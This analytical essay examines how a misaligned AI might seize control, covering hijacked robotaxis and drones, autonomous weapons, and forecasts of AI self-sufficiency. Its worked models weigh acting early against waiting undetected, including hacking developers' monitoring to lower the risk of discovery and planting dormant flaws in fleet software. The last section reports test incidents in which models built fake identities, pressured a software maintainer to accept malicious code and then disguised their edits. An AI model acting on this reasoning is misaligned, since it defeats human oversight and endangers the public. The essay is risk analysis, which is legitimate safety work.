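Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. These are nearly all of its Californian fleet, which therefore has about 2,100 cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the fleet completed about 51,000 rides a day in September 2026 and drove nearly half of its miles without a passenger.

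That is about 24 rides a day for each car. If the average ride took 15 to 20 minutes and the cars spent about as long driving empty, each car was moving for 12 to 16 hours a day, and on average 1,050 to 1,400 of the 2,100 were on the road at once. This estimate already allows for charging, cleaning and repairs because it is based on actual rides. More cars could have been driving at once, since some were parked only for lack of customers. If the same proportions hold everywhere, an average of 2,000 to 2,700 of Waymo's 4,000 cars are moving at once, across 13 metropolitan areas.

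Without people, the number of working cars would soon fall, because depot staff plug them in to charge. The electric Jaguars that Waymo has used for years have an official range of about 380 kilometres, or about 16 hours of city driving at 24 kilometres an hour. If the cars' charge levels were spread evenly between full and empty when the staff walked out, half of the cars would stop within about eight hours.

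Losing the network would stop them sooner. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed and so many Waymo cars requested guidance from remote staff that the replies came late. Some cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo will need more of these remote workers as it expands its fleet, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). An AI that had taken over the fleet could perhaps answer these requests itself, but it would also have to keep the mobile network running and stop Waymo's engineers from disconnecting the servers.

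### Hijacking

Some robots have had very poor security. In September 2025, researchers reported that an attacker within wireless range could take complete control of several Unitree models, including two humanoids, and that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said in late September that it had fixed most of these problems. Earlier that year, two of the same researchers had found that an older Unitree robot dog came with an undocumented service that could let outsiders control it over the internet.

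Cars have had similar flaws. In 2015 two researchers miles away cut a Jeep's power while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2022 hackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow without taking control of any cars. They sent false bookings through a taxi app, and dozens of human drivers went to the same street.

These cases show that an outsider can sometimes take control of one machine or misdirect a small group. Taking a large fleet is harder if its machines come from many makers, because a flaw in one maker's software may not exist in another's. Humanoids are a fairly easy target by this measure. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree supply about three-quarters of the market, according to ChinaTechNews. If an AI had a 30 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one maker's robots, it would have a 9 per cent chance of getting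 into both companies' products. If eight companies shared that three-quarters of the market, the chance of getting into all of them would be less than one in 10,000.

The real odds would be better for the AI, because makers often buy the same chips and build on the same free software, so one flaw can affect several of them. An intruder might also break into the system a maker uses to send out updates, rather than into individual robots, which is the danger the RAND analysts warned about. This would take only one successful intrusion per maker, though each maker has a strong reason to guard its update system better than it guards any single robot.

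Owners cannot avoid the problem just by disconnecting their robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, point out that a permanent network link is a security risk, but without one, shutting down a fleet may require sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. They also describe trials in which text on posters and bags misled robots that use language models, so an attacker may sometimes be able to influence a robot without entering its network.

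Military drones are more varied than humanoids. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies develop or make drones that use AI, and that soldiers can choose among 46 such products on a state marketplace. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also fly many drones on a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so there is no radio link to attack. Jamming brings down a great many of the others, but it only stops their operators from using them and would not give an AI working drones to defend a site.

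### Weapons that choose their own targets

If an army put an AI in charge of its drones, the AI would not have to hijack them. Armed forces have begun to let software make some decisions, but so far that software has been very limited.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators had programmed only a rough destination and left the final choice of target to AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The investigators also read unencrypted data on chips from drones that had come down without exploding, and found that the software had learned to recognise targets such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents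 first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the drone's computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars.

Tu.no reports that both sides had previously used AI only to hit targets that an operator had chosen, but this may be wrong. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) retells a New Scientist article in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes a Ukrainian trial about two years earlier. After the drones lost contact with their operators, they searched an area and attacked what they found, and the developers later saw destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Neither account comes from a neutral party, and no outside observer appears to have watched the trial. Both accounts describe experiments, and the trial did not lead to wide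 use.

Russia and Ukraine launch thousands of drones a day, and pilots still fly most of them, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (AsiaOne, 2026). AI more often helps with part of the job, such as navigating when jamming blocks satellite signals, recognising a vehicle, or steering the last stretch after the pilot has picked a target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, and worries that the pressure to use them will push aside human decisions about sparing civilians.

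Greater autonomy would not necessarily make these drones more useful to a misaligned AI. A program that recognises propane tanks cannot plan, so it could not join a revolt. A drone that works without a radio link may also be harder for an AI to redirect, because it cannot receive new orders after launch. The AI would have to act before launch, by choosing the search area or changing which objects the software classifies as targets.

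The planning system therefore matters more than the drone. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. He predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. A single system would help an army defend a 1,200-kilometre front, but it would also remove some of the protection that comes from having hundreds of different drones. An AI that ran the system could influence all of them through orders that their crews would think were genuine.

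Ukraine's principle is that a human takes part in every combat decision. Tsvok acknowledged that AI may become so fast that people slow it down, and asked how they could keep up with its proposals. An officer who had to approve one recommendation a minute would make 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, with no time to check the images behind more than a few. If the system had been right every day for a year, the officer would probably approve nearly all of them. A misaligned AI would then have something close to command, even though a person still gave every order.

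The great powers have not ruled out weapons that strike without human approval. A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. China told a United Nations meeting in 2022 that some autonomous weapons were unacceptable, but described them so narrowly that few real weapons would fit. One feature it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover drones.

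Alt and colleagues worry that military automation would weaken the last check on a coup, which is that soldiers have to go along with it. They argue that enough automation could cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few at the top. The same would apply to an AI takeover, and an AI that already controlled the planning network might not need even those few to understand what they were agreeing to. The check is still strong today, because an attack by thousands of small drones takes thousands of people to prepare, and many of them would question an order to attack their own capital.

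### Whether a language model can work a robot

A model that can run a company network may still be bad at controlling a robot. In Butter-Bench, a test that Andon Labs published in October 2025, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and tried to run errands in an office, such as finding the butter and bringing it to someone. The best model averaged 40 per cent, while people using the same controls averaged 95 per cent. The robot had no hands, so much of the difficulty was in navigating and understanding what people were doing.

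The following month, Anthropic reported a more encouraging result from an experiment in which two teams of its employees, none of them roboticists, had to get a Unitree robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Claude helped mostly by connecting to the robot and writing code for it. Both experiments are more than a year old and used models that their developers have since replaced several times, so a current model would very likely do better.

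A language model could not learn fine handwork just by reading about it. Alt and colleagues note that even models trained on large and varied collections of robot data fail at manipulation tasks they have not seen before. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 can work in kitchens and bedrooms that are new to it, but its developers needed data from many kinds of robot, as well as subtask labels that people wrote by hand. A language model without this skill could still give orders to a model like π0.5.

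An AI could use many machines without controlling their movements itself. A driverless taxi needs only a destination and a long-range drone needs only a route, because their own software handles the rest. An AI could therefore use taxis and drones well before it could use a humanoid for general work. Its skill at controlling robot hands would start to matter only when it wanted robots to replace mechanics and electricians.

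### Open force and hidden flaws

People would notice within minutes if hundreds of taxis drove to the same bridge. They might first blame a fault or a human hacker, but Waymo could disconnect the fleet without knowing who was responsible, and the city could tow the cars away. An attack by military drones would be even more obvious. The AI would have to win before people reacted, or have enough force left to stop them from reacting.

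If an AI wrote part of a fleet's software, it could leave in a hidden flaw that stayed inactive until the AI sent a signal, so operators would have no warning. Armies may already be giving AI the opportunity to do this. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Russian operators hand entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. There is no evidence that any of these agents has sabotaged its work. But an engineer on a tight deadline is unlikely to read every line of a guidance program that an agent wrote.

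The larger the fleet, the more likely someone is to find the flaw by accident. If it appears once in every million hours of driving, a single test car would probably never reveal it, but Waymo's 4,000 cars, each moving for 14 hours a day, drive a million hours in about 18 days. An AI would therefore need a flaw that almost never appeared by chance, and it could not safely test that flaw on the real fleet. Drones that fly once, for 20 minutes, give their makers much less flight data for finding a flaw. When a drone crashes in a war, people naturally assume the enemy jammed it.

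An AI that seized robotaxis or humanoid robots could cause disruption but not much more. It could block roads, damage property and hurt people, perhaps while it attacked something else. It would have trouble using the machines for coercion, because their owners could end the threat by switching them off, and a city can do without robotaxis far more easily than it can do without water.

An army at war cannot easily switch off its drones. An AI that ran the army's planning network could threaten to stop the drones or turn them on the army's own side, and the generals would have to weigh resisting it against the risk of losing the war. The AI could also use the drones to guard its servers. If the crews were loyal to the AI or deceived by it, it could command the drone force without coercing anyone. It would still depend on people, because a force that uses up thousands of drones a day needs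 them to build, arm and launch the next day's supply.

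## When AI could do without human workers

An AI would depend on the people who build, arm and launch an army's drones. It would also depend on electricians, miners, lorry drivers and chip engineers, because its own computers would stop without them, and few of them work for AI companies. It could do without all these workers only when machines under its control could do all of their work. Forecasters' estimates of when that might happen range from less than five years away to never.

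### Why an AI would need people alive

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra set a test for self-sufficiency: AI systems, with the industry that supports them, must be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The test supports an argument about extinction:

1. An AI runs on machines that need power and wear out.
2. People do much of the work of running, repairing and replacing those machines.
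3. If everyone died before AI-controlled machines could take over this work, the AI's computers would eventually stop.
4. An AI that killed everyone to further some long-term aim would need to keep running afterwards.

So an AI that planned human extinction would have to become self-sufficient first.

A post by AI Impacts, a research group, makes much the same argument and considers how the argument could fail. An AI might not care whether it survived, like a person who commits murder-suicide. But an AI without long-term aims would have less reason to seek power. An AI could also destroy itself and everyone else by mistake, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

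The AI would have more time to replace its chips than its electricity supply. AI Impacts estimates that a processor lasts about five to seven years. If a data centre's processors varied evenly in age and each lasted six years, half would still work three years after people disappeared, and spares in a warehouse would last longer. Its backup generators, however, would run out of fuel within days. An AI with a secure power supply and some robots to maintain it could therefore survive at first, but it would need to build a chip plant within a few years. A commenter on the post complained that it overlooked partial solutions like this. Such a plan would be risky, though, because the AI's survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

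In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes "adequacy", where machines can just barely keep an industry going alone, from "supremacy", where the industry would produce more if the people left. If an AI that had only reached adequacy lost its human workers and its output fell by 90 per cent, recovery would take over three years even if output doubled every year. Such an AI would be self-sufficient, but it would usually do better to keep people at work.

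Takeover could come long before then, as Cotra acknowledges, and AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study of extinction, similarly argues that an AI already in control could take any length of time to cause extinction. To show that taking control may require little killing, it cites the Dutch surrender to Germany in 1940, with 1,150 deaths in a country of 9 million. That figure appears to count only deaths from the bombing of Rotterdam and leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting. Germany also had an army to occupy the country afterwards, whereas an AI without robots would need people to do this.

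The writer Alexey Turchin similarly argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, or rule over people without robots, but would need machines to run a world without people. He argues that ordinary robots would be enough, without the nanotechnology in many AI takeover stories, where microscopic robots copy themselves. An AI could gain power in one country through people it controlled and build up a robot industry there before it attacked anyone else.

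Turchin guesses that building the robot economy might take about a year, and that chip plants would be the main difficulty. This looks much too fast. Turchin also says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, so a country with 2 per cent of world industry would have to double its industry between five and six times in that year, or about once every two months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even with experienced staff from Taiwan.

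### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written a good deal about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

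Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. If that period has already begun, Cotra's forecast is not far from the lower end of the range. So much of their disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots count as the prototype.

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and Cotra suspects that these are not very useful mainly because the software controlling them is poor. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, above all the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

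The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), makes the fullest case for doubting that humanoid robots will learn to use their hands as well as people do. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light touch, around 1,000 in each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

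Several companies hope that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, much as language models learn from text. Brooks argued that earlier successes of this kind relied on decades of work on ways to record and process speech and images. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, so the videos leave out much of the information a robot needs to learn dexterity. He expected that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would take more than ten years to become profitable.

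Brooks's company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in humanoids failing, though he also has decades of experience building them. The match experiment is less discouraging than he suggests, because the woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked 24 hours a day instead of eight would do three-quarters as much work a day. It would be fast enough for many repairs, but too slow to catch a falling part.

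Newer evidence supports both sides. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes groups of AgiBot's G2 robots working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But Elon Musk told investors in Tesla's second-quarter call of 2026 that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks, and that the robots in impressive online videos were following a program or under remote control. Musk had a reason to belittle Tesla's competitors, because he was promising that its robot, Optimus, would be the first to do such tasks, but he had no reason to belittle the technology as a whole.

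### Repairs and unwritten knowledge

A robot that can do a job may still break down too often to be useful. Lee imagines one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. The number of robots at work at any time is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. A factory making 10,000 robots a year would keep only about 190 at work if each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, but 50,000 if each lasted five years. In the long run, doubling how long robots last would increase the number at work as much as doubling the number of factories.

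*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) expresses this as a threshold. In its model, each working robot helps to make *r* new robots a year, and a fraction *d* of all robots wear out each year. Robots can increase their own numbers if *r* divided by *d* is more than one, but below one they dwindle unless people keep making more. For example, robots that each add half a robot a year and last one year have a ratio of 0.5, so they would die out. If they lasted four years, the ratio would be 2, and their numbers would double about every 2.8 years. The model also allows *r* to rise as robots become more numerous, so a robot population too small to sustain itself might be able to do so once it was larger.

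Lee's other doubt concerns *tacit knowledge*, skills that people have but have never written down. He thinks that if everybody in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working.

Cotra answers that companies would profit from training AI to do what those workers do, so the AI would already have much of their knowledge before it had to manage without them. She adds that AI might also become much better at learning an unfamiliar job, by reading what was available, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. But trial and error could be slow in chipmaking, because an advanced chip takes several months to make and a mistake may not show up for a long time. Meanwhile, the chips the AI already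 had would be ageing.

In Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*|

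## Acting early or waiting to be handed control

An AI that sought power today would have to rely mainly on hacking and people. In a few years it might have many more robots to command, and armies may have given AI a larger role in planning. Its route to power would therefore depend on how long it could safely wait.

### Why an undetected AI might wait

Shulman told Patel that hacking for money, bargaining and threats are mostly for AIs that have to act early. AIs that had secretly escaped their developers' control could let people keep building chip plants, robots and automated weapons. The takeover might then consist of a government giving its army an order and the army not obeying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such a moment the "turn" and suggests that it could also come once an AI had enough political influence, or once people depended on it so heavily that they would give up control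 willingly.

These AIs would still have begun by hacking their developers' controls. Shulman thinks people could lose control at this point without knowing it, and keep receiving reports that the AI is behaving well. Keeping quiet would also protect the AIs' hardware. Shulman's example is a model that takes up 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so the model would need 500 to 1,000 of them. Few places have that many, and people know where most of those places are.

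Shulman says an AI might still act early if it expects its developers to replace it with a newer AI that has different aims, or to discover that it is misaligned. How long an AI would have to wait also depends on rivalry between countries. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building a robot army that it doesn't fully trust, but a country in a close race may feel that it can't. An AI that waits would therefore be given control of such an army sooner in a closer race.

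Waiting would be difficult for a misaligned AI, because training rewards it for doing well at whatever people can evaluate. If people asked it for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, it would have to write a good one. Developers can also stage false opportunities to see whether the AI takes them. Shulman says no human conspiracy has faced such conditions. Partly for this reason, in 2023 he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or five, despite having described many ways it could happen.

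### Takeover compared with the best alternative

An AI with a fair chance of taking over might still prefer not to try. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. The choice depends on how much the AI likes that alternative, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

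In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. But she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name, and if she failed she might go to prison. Suppose she rates her present life at 5, success at 8 (after allowing for what she would have to do) and failure at −10. She should try only if her chance of success, *p*, satisfies 8*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5, which requires *p* to be above 83 per cent.

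Carlsmith argues that many accounts of AI takeover can skip this comparison because they assume that the AI could take over very easily, by many paths. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and an AI that dislikes lying can pick a path that needs no lies. Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make just one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can repeatedly check that it has made it. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance of somebody destroying the paperclip, takeover would be much less attractive to the AI.

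When an AI has only a few paths to power, its dislikes can affect which one it takes. Training that penalised hacking and lying would discourage most of the early routes, but would do less to discourage accepting a job that people offered. Waiting may also leave the AI with more to control. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy the kingdom to rule it. An AI that took power through blackouts and sabotage would control a damaged economy, while one that waited might control working robot factories. Both considerations favour waiting if the AI can survive that long.

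In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Matthew Barnett argued that the benign alternative could be quite good. An AI might ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services and lawfully buy many paperclips. Like Bales, Barnett warned that an AI that used force might have to fight other AIs as well as people. Another commenter put the value of the benign alternative very close to zero because the AI's values would hardly overlap with people's. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since two parties can trade without wanting the same things. But Barnett's AI would need people to let it own property and to respect that property later, and people have not yet agreed to either.

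### A worked example

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward at every step and faces a constant risk of shutdown. In one example, the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the AI values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. If it stays under human control, it can expect the equivalent of about 50 rewards. If it gets rid of the off switch, it can expect 99, minus whatever it loses in the confrontation. Confrontation is therefore the better choice for the AI unless it would lose more than about 49 rewards.

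Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it could fail and failure meant shutdown, the AI in this example would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to make confrontation worthwhile, even if trying had no other drawback. The AI's prospects also never change in the model, so it should confront people either at once or never. But an AI that was waiting for robots would expect its prospects to improve.

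A simpler model can include that improvement. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. If the AI acts now, by cyber and social means, it has a 0.05 chance of success. If it waits 36 months for an economy run by robots, its chance rises to 0.6. While it waits, it faces a hazard *h*, the monthly chance of being discovered, retrained or replaced. Its chance of lasting 36 months is (1 − *h*)^36, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *h*)^36. The last column of the table adds a third option, cooperation, in which the AI admits its aims and its developers satisfy some of them. This is worth 0.1.

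| Monthly hazard | Chance of lasting 36 months | Value of waiting | Better of acting now and waiting | Best choice if cooperating is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 0.42 | Wait | Wait |
| 2% | 48% | 0.29 | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | 16% | 0.095 | Wait | Cooperate |
| 10% | 2% | 0.014 | Act now | Cooperate |

Waiting and acting now are equally good when the hazard is about 6.7 per cent a month. A model with an even chance of being replaced within six months faces a hazard of about 11 per cent a month, before counting the risk of discovery, so it would have little reason to wait unless it expected its successors to share its aims.

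The break-even hazard falls quickly as the wait gets longer. With the same odds of success, a ten-year wait for self-sufficient AI, in line with Cotra's forecast, would beat acting now only if the hazard were below about 2 per cent a month. A fifty-year wait, in line with Lee's forecast, would require a hazard below about 0.4 per cent a month. But an AI might not have to wait for self-sufficiency if a government put it in charge of an army sooner.

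In this model, closer monitoring makes an early attempt more likely but a successful takeover less likely. An AI that has no option to cooperate and faces a 1 per cent hazard waits, and has a 42 per cent chance of eventually taking over. If the hazard is 10 per cent, it acts at once and has a 5 per cent chance. People would see more attempts and might conclude that the danger was growing, even though a takeover had become less likely. A failed attempt could still do a lot of damage.

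### What the example leaves out

The model allows the AI to act only now or after 36 months. If its chance of success instead rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.6 over that period, the AI should wait as long as another month would raise the chance by a larger proportion than the hazard would reduce it. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the best time to act would be after about 16 months, when the chance of success would be 0.29. At the start, that plan is worth 0.13, which is more than cooperating is worth. After 16 months, the AI would probably use a mixture of routes, because some of the robots would exist but people would still do most of the work.

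An AI can also make partial gains, such as copying itself to an outside server or weakening the software that monitors it, and then keep waiting. Suppose it could cut the hazard from 5 per cent to 1 per cent by hacking its developers' monitoring, but would lose everything if caught. A successful hack would raise the value of waiting from 0.095 to 0.42, so the hack would be worth trying if it had more than about a 24 per cent chance of working, even with cooperation on offer. This fits Shulman's account, in which hacking comes first and makes waiting safer.

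Rival AIs would make waiting less attractive. While one AI waited, another with different aims might take over or provoke a crackdown. The waiting AI could also be exposed when another was caught. If five misaligned AIs each had a 2 per cent chance of being caught in a given month, and catching one led investigators to the rest, each would face a nearly 10 per cent chance of exposure that month. Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are likely to be misaligned together, and that similar training may produce similar faults at different companies. AIs with a common fault might find it easier to cooperate, but investigators who caught one would know what to look for in the others.

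An AI may also misjudge its chances of success. At a hazard of 5 per cent, an AI that mistook a 5 per cent chance for 20 per cent would act now, while one that judged its chances accurately would cooperate. If many AIs faced this choice, the first to act would tend to be those that had overestimated their chances. Early attempts might therefore look clumsy, and people could wrongly conclude that the AIs still waiting were no more capable.

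### Why people and an AI might not reach a deal

Cooperation worth 0.1 is useful to an AI only if people offer it and the AI believes them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines how bargaining might fail between people and AIs with roughly human-level power. It uses a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, its expected payoff from fighting is *p*(1 − *d*), and people's is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

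Fighting wastes resources, so there is always some way to divide them that both sides should prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. In general, if *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war would destroy, the range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but this must be a slip, since both ends would then be 0.4 in this example.

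The range is exactly *d* wide. People who lose almost nothing by switching off a misbehaving chatbot therefore have little reason to offer it anything. If an economy came to depend on AI, shutting the AI down would be expensive, so people would have more reason to bargain, but from a weaker position.

Hidden information can prevent a deal between an AI and people. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, while people put its chance at 20 per cent. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is being fought over, the AI expects war to get it 56 per cent of the original total, and people expect 64 per cent. Neither side will accept less than that in a deal, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. The AI could not easily correct people's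 estimate, since showing them the flaw it meant to exploit would let them repair it.

Promises are a harder problem. In the worked example, people have a 95 per cent chance of defeating the AI now but only 40 per cent in three years, so they would want to shut it down now. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would lose most of its bargaining power at once.

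*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side's precautions give the other more reason to act. But the dilemma arises only when people know they have an opponent. An AI that expects to grow stronger has a strong reason to keep them from finding out. Experts disagree about whether people would find out anyway.

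Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is more hopeful about AIs that are too weak to expect much from either fighting or waiting. It describes a scenario in which a company is using a misaligned model called CoCo-Q in March 2028. CoCo-Q finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a good enough chance of taking over to justify the risk. It quietly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

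CoCo-Q gains from this only if CoCo-R happens to share its aims or chooses to reward it. CoCo-Q could secretly try to shape CoCo-R's training, but its own developers had failed to give it the aims they wanted even though they were working openly. Redwood Research therefore suggests that the company offer CoCo-Q a deal. CoCo-Q would reveal evidence of its misalignment and stop its sabotage. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests, but would hold most of it back until people could check that CoCo-Q had kept its word.

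CoCo-Q would have to trust people who could take its confession and then retrain it. If it thought there was a 50% chance they would keep their promise, they would have to offer something worth 0.2 to make the deal worth 0.1. A follow-up post, *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, adds that an AI company has no authority to promise resources on behalf of humanity. If AI improved very quickly, there might also be little time between models too weak to be worth making a deal with and models too strong to accept one.

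### Granting access a little at a time

In the worked example, the AI's chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.6 without the AI doing anything, because people build the robots and connect them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research argue that society may drift into a "state of vulnerability" in a similar way. In that state, an advanced AI has, or could get, enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

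People could give an AI the access it needs to take control. A company that is careful at first may give its AI more permissions as the AI improves, because each one saves money or helps the company keep up with a competitor. An AI could also get this access by exploiting security flaws or persuading people to grant it. Either way, this could happen without anything going visibly wrong. Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" when the conditions for it exist but it has not yet happened. Safeguards may be holding, or the AI may still be gathering resources, and people might not know which.

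Stix and colleagues think society would eventually lose control, because every change in an AI's abilities or access is another chance for that to happen. They also point out that perfect alignment would not remove the danger, since an AI can malfunction without having aims of its own. But whether loss of control is eventually likely depends on whether the risk falls over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, it would never add up to more than about 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues recommend ways to reduce the risk, such as giving an AI only the permissions its task requires. Withholding permissions would also give a misaligned AI less reason to wait.

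Carlsmith likewise expects that humanity will by default depend on restricting what its AIs can do, on the AIs not wanting power, or on a mix of the two. He is more hopeful about preventing any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over alone. But that would require other powerful AIs to keep each one in check, and people would be in serious trouble if those AIs went rogue too.

### Whether current models plan that far ahead

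All of this assumes an AI that cares about what happens in three years, and current models may not. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls this assumption about time horizons a weak point in the classic arguments. A model that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes has no use for computers that would take an hour to steal. Many commercially useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong argument that companies need AIs that care about the indefinite future.

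A model may not have one stable set of aims either. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* considers AIs whose apparent goals vary with the prompt, the task or time. Its author thinks some simple deals would still work with them, but a secret plan lasting three years requires much more consistency. If developers retrained a model six times in that period, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leaving its aims intact, the chance of those aims surviving all six would be only 26 per cent. That is equivalent to a hazard of about 3.7 per cent a month, not counting the risk of discovery.

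However, a model could wait without remembering a plan. Each copy could work out whether to act yet and, if not, continue its assigned task. Copies that shared an aim and reasoned alike would keep reaching the same answer until conditions changed. They would not need to communicate, so investigators would have no messages to intercept.

A misaligned AI with a short horizon would probably use whatever access its current task gave it. For a coding agent, that would usually be access to other computers. It would have no reason to wait for robots that people might build later. Its horizon could lengthen as people gave it longer jobs. Carlsmith's examples include managing a retirement portfolio and helping a company grow over the next five years. An AI would have to care about results years away to do either well.

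## Which routes misbehaving models have taken so far

In 2026, AI agents in security tests used whatever access their tasks gave them, roughly as one would expect of AIs with short-term goals. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems, invented people to pressure a programmer, and looked for money to spend. None of them used a robot or a vehicle, but nobody had given them one. They were trying to finish a test or find out how it was scored, and investigators found no sign that they wanted lasting power over anyone.

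### Malicious code and invented people

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, where they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

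In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The model researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent files to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the files.

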